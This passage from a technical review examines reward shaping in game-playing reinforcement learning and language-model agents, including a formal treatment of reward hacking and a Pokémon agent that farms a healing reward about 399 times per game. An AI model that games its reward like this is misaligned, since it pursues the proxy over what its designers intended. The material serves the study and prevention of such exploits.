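The weights changed during training. Early on, agents received a large reward for picking up the enemy's flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled, and agents defended their base more often. As with team spirit in OpenAI Five, the best reward changed as the agents improved. Quake's own points system, which the researchers used for comparison, has no penalty for an enemy capture.

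The finished agents won more often than strong human players. Agents trained on Quake's points stopped improving at a lower level, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The win-only agents had almost no chance to learn, because all the agents acted 15 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of less than seven seconds. At the start of a five-minute game, the game's result had a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and a minute before the end it had about 0.01 per cent of its full weight. The win-only agents might have done better with a longer horizon.

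The finished agents also had a new kind of network that worked on two timescales. A simpler task, in which two agents fetched flags with no opponents, helps separate the effects of the two improvements.

| Agent, trained on Capture the Flag | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake's points | 9 |
| Population of agents, Quake's points | 14 |
| Population of agents, evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with the two-timescale network | 37 |

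Replacing Quake's points with evolved rewards raised the score from 14 to 23. This is good evidence that the evolved rewards taught agents to move around and cooperate better. It is weaker evidence about bias, because an agent that collects flags at the expense of defence loses nothing when there is no enemy.

The main drawback of training a population of agents is the computing power it takes. Each of the 30 agents learned from about 450,000 games, or more than four years of play, and 1,920 copies of the game ran in parallel. Training 30 agents the size of OpenAI Five would have taken roughly 30 times the computing power that OpenAI Five used.

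Jaderberg and colleagues also describe the selection as greedy. It favours weights that help soon, so it can discard a reward that would have helped after longer training. And it penalises only weaknesses that other agents in the population exploit. Two professional games testers, who were allowed to talk to each other, studied the agents' favourite routes on one fixed map and could beat them consistently after six hours. On newly generated maps, the testers won only 25 per cent of games.

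### Separate value estimates in Honor of Kings

Like Dota 2, Tencent's mobile game Honor of Kings has two teams of five heroes, but *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that its map is smaller and its matches are usually shorter. Tencent's agent for the game learned from a shaped reward much like OpenAI's. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes sorting the reward into five groups and training a separate value estimate, called a value head, for each.

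| Group | Some of its rewards and their weights |
|---|---|
| Farming | Gold 0.005, experience 0.001, mana 0.05 |
| Kills | Killing a hero 1, assisting 1, dying −1 |
| Damage | The hero's own health 3, hurting enemy heroes 0.3 |
| Pushing | Attacking turrets 1, attacking the enemy's home base 1 |
| Winning | Destroying the enemy's home base 2.5 |

The agent earns reward for gold steadily throughout the game, but reward for winning only once, at the end. A single value estimate has to predict the sum of the two, so errors about one can hide errors about the other. Separate value heads let the network learn to predict each reward separately. The program then adds the estimates together to train the policy.

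Because of that addition, the heads do not remove the bias. If $R_k$ is the return from group $k$, $V_k$ is its estimate and $w_k$ is its weight, then

$$\sum_k w_k\,(R_k - V_k) = R - V$$

where $R$ and $V$ are the weighted totals. The policy still learns to maximise the total. In a position where farming is worth 3 and winning is worth −1, the total is 2, so the agent prefers it to one where farming is worth 0 and winning is worth 1.5. Separate heads make such totals more accurate, but a designer who wants the agent to prefer the second position has to change the weights.

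The weights did not favour winning any more than OpenAI's did. A win was worth as much as 500 gold, compared with 833 gold at the start of a game for OpenAI Five, though gold is not worth the same in both games. The discount also reduced the influence of the result. An earlier Tencent agent, which played one-on-one Honor of Kings, discounted rewards with a half-life of about 46 seconds, according to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). At that rate, a win five minutes away has about 1 per cent of its full weight.

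In an ablation with equal training time and hardware, the five heads produced a higher Elo rating than a single value estimate like OpenAI Five's. Elo depends on match results, so the agent got better at winning, not just at collecting reward. But the ablations did not compare different reward weights, so they cannot show how much the shaped reward weakened the agent.

The finished agent could play 40 heroes. It won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams in early 2020, and 97.7 per cent of 642,047 public matches against top-ranked players. One professional coach called how it shared out resources "a bit weird but effective". This could be a bias from the reward or good play that people had missed. After copying some of it, the coach's team earned slightly more gold and experience in parts of the game.

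The extra heads need little extra computation, since they add only a few outputs to the network. The full training run still took 336 hours on 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs.

### Phasing out the extra reward

A designer could also use the extra reward early in training and then withdraw it:

$$r = r_{\text{win}} + \beta\, r_{\text{extra}}$$

Here β, the weight on the extra reward, falls from 1 to 0 during training. By the end, the agent learns only from winning, and the extra reward can influence it only through behavior it has already learned.

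However, the value function has to adjust to a new reward each time β falls. The horizon also has to be long enough for the agent to learn from the match result alone. With a half-life of 46 seconds, an agent in the opening of a long match would have almost nothing to learn from once β reached 0. Tencent's 2020 agent kept its dense rewards.

The evidence for withdrawing shaped reward comes from smaller problems. In µRTS, Huang and Ontañón's agent learned from wins and losses while a helper trained on shaped reward chose fewer and fewer of its moves. *RSPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, which explore under both shaped and outcome rewards, but the final policy learns only from the outcome. *RSPO* reports improvements on simulated household tasks and web shopping, neither of which has an opponent who can exploit the agent's bad habits.

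### Starting from human games

Imitation is another way to make a win-or-loss reward usable. An agent that already plays reasonably well wins some of its first training games, so it can learn from the results. By contrast, the agents in *StarCraft II* started from random parameters and never won a game.

Some researchers after AlphaStar kept extra rewards even when they also used imitation. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a StarCraft II agent that first imitated human games and then learned from a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus several other rewards. Coefficients kept the game's result as the largest part of the total reward.

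Making the reward for the result larger than all the smaller rewards combined limits the bias but does not remove it. If a win and a loss differ by 2 and the smaller rewards can never add up to more than 0.5 in a game, an agent will always prefer a certain win to a certain loss. But a plan that raises the chance of winning from 60 to 70 per cent adds only 0.2 to the expected reward, so the agent would reject it if it meant giving up 0.3 in smaller rewards.

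That project was also small. Its agent made about 16 million decisions during reinforcement learning, equal to five or six of OpenAI Five's largest batches, and trained against the game's Easy and Medium opponents. One version kept learning from human games during reinforcement learning to avoid forgetting how people play. The results cannot show what such a reward would do to a professional-level agent.

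Other StarCraft II developers supplied human knowledge outside the reward. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an agent that played Zerg, combined imitation and league training with rule-guided policy search. A designer can remove the reward for a strategy and still favour it through a rule, so a simpler reward does not necessarily make an agent less biased.

Imitation needs a large supply of human games. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) stresses that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster only when training began with human demonstrations. Even with human data, training took a lot of computation. Each agent in the January 2019 prototype's league used 16 of Google's TPU chips for 14 days and played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft II. Imitation can also replace a bias towards gold or towers with one towards human habits, as AlphaStar's openings suggest.

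In offline training, an agent learns entirely from recorded games. This avoids running the game during training, but the agent cannot test a plan that appears in none of the recordings. Offline training does not require a win-or-loss reward. *Hokoff* (2024), a collection of recorded Honor of Kings games for such research, divides the reward into several groups and gives each hero a weighted sum. Its rewards are zero-sum, as OpenAI Five's were.

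### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy reward is reliable only for familiar behaviour, a designer can penalise the agent for departing from it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this idea into a definition of reward hacking and a method for preventing it.

They begin with a *base policy*, such as typical human behaviour. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy:

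$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here $J(\pi, R)$ is the average discounted return of policy π under the true reward $R$. The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies and agents that merely fall short of the best possible play. If an early version of OpenAI Five is the base policy, the later versions were not hacking their reward, because they won far more often.

The main theorem gives a minimum for how much the true return improves. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the improvements over the base policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

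$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among states and actions. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a proxy improvement of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4 while the proxy improvement stays the same, the minimum falls to −0.25, so the agent may have become worse. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty based on χ².

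AlphaStar's KL penalty also kept an agent near a reference policy, but it compared the probabilities of actions. Small differences in actions can add up and lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy by that measure, but took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

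They also prefer χ² to KL because it rises faster when the agent seeks out situations that are rare for the base policy. For example, if the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time in some state and the agent's share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the KL divergence grows about 11-fold and χ² about 30-fold.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best strength tested for each penalty. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

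| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented hacking in all four environments, while the penalty on actions barely changed the base policy's result in two of them. But the pandemic agent still performed far worse than one trained on the true reward. Choosing the best penalty strength also required knowing the true reward, which designers often cannot measure. This would be less of a problem in a competitive game, where they can count wins.

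None of the environments was a competitive game, and the only one resembling a game was a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The method would be difficult to apply to Dota 2 because OpenAI Five started from random parameters and so had no competent base policy. A reward for winning is also zero until the last step, so it correlates only weakly with the rewards for gold or towers at each moment. Designers would probably have to use the change in the estimated chance of winning instead.

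Even then, the penalty could limit a superhuman agent, which has to reach situations that its base policy rarely or never reaches. The method also requires a second network to estimate how far the agent departs from the base policy.

### What a Pokémon agent exploited

Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, shows what shaped reward can do when no opponent is learning. The player explores a large world, catches creatures and uses them in battles. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the story with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. The agents made tens of thousands of decisions per game and received four kinds of reward.

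| Reward | Amount | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each important battle or story step | Agents often skipped Misty, the second gym leader |
| Exploration | 0.005 for each new location | At ten times the amount, agents avoided battles to explore |
| Healing | 2.5 times the share of health regained | Some agents fought repeatedly in order to heal |
| Levels | 0.5 per level up to a total of 22, then 0.125 | Agents progressed slightly further without it |

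The healing reward caused the clearest exploit. Agents that started with Bulbasaur, a plant creature, learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Bulbasaur and the Zubat drained health from each other, so the battle went on almost indefinitely. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center for another healing reward. These agents healed about 399 times per game, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle, and none reached Cerulean City, the last town in the task. Without the healing reward, agents that started with Bulbasaur reached the city in 26 per cent of games.

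The formula rewarded gains in health but did not penalise losses. Each time a creature lost half its health and recovered it, the agent earned 1.25, so two such recoveries were worth more than a story event. OpenAI Five's health reward avoided this by also subtracting reward for damage.

Removing the healing reward was only a partial solution, because the reward had trapped agents with one starting creature but helped those that started with Squirtle. Without it, the Squirtle agents almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, which also serve as restart points after a defeat. On average they completed 3.94 of the seven milestones instead of 4.19.

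The exploration reward was also hard to set. Without it, agents visited about 35 locations and completed no milestones. With the normal reward, 99 per cent of agents beat Brock, the first gym leader, but only 4 per cent did when the reward was ten times as large. The level reward may have been unnecessary. Agents trained without it completed 4.60 milestones, and their strongest creature reached nearly the same level as with it, although results varied widely between runs.

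One mistake came from discounting. When agents could choose their first creature, they consistently took Charmander, which is weak against Brock, because reaching Squirtle took one more step. With a discount factor of 0.997, delaying the event reward of 2 by one step reduces its value by 0.006. Beating Brock earns another 2, but more than 3,000 steps later, so that reward is worth only about 0.0002 at the time of the choice. On these two rewards alone, the agent should take Charmander even if doing so guarantees a loss to Brock.

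Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that Pokémon Red agents still often fall into loops of actions or keep opening menus. They added mechanisms to detect and discourage loops, and a dense reward divided into stages. Their tasks end with the first battle against the player's rival, which comes long before the cave where the Bulbasaur agents fought Zubats.

### Rewards at every turn for language models

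*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) compared sparse and dense rewards for language models in TextWorld, which generates small text adventures. The models play by reading a description of the situation and writing a command. Dense rewards made training faster, but the agents' performance and stability depended heavily on the learning algorithm. The main measure was the share of quests completed, so an agent could not score well by collecting step rewards and ignoring its quest.

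A difference in learning speed can come from better credit assignment or from a change in the agent's objective. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used three rewards that help to separate these effects. The first covered only the final outcome. The second added rewards for intermediate steps but gave the whole sum at the end, and the third gave the same rewards turn by turn. The last two have the same total return, so they favour the same behaviour.

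Rewarding the agent after each turn worked best in both search and game tasks. Its advantage over giving the same total reward at the end must come from timing, which makes it easier for the agent to tell which turn earned which reward. OpenAI's Dota 2 experiment, which rewarded only wins and losses, could not separate the effect of timing from the effect of the total reward.

One algorithm that Wei and colleagues tested needs exponentially more attempts as games get longer, because it tries $G$ alternatives at every turn and continues from each. A task with $K$ turns therefore requires $G^{K-1}$ complete attempts. With eight alternatives, a five-turn task needs 4,096 attempts and a 20-turn task more than 10¹⁷. Their version of PPO avoids this by learning a value function.

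These comparisons reveal little about what agents would exploit in longer games. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, warns that every added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit. But the basic TextWorld quest had two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution, and agents usually had at most 12 turns to complete it, too few for an exploit such as healing 399 times.
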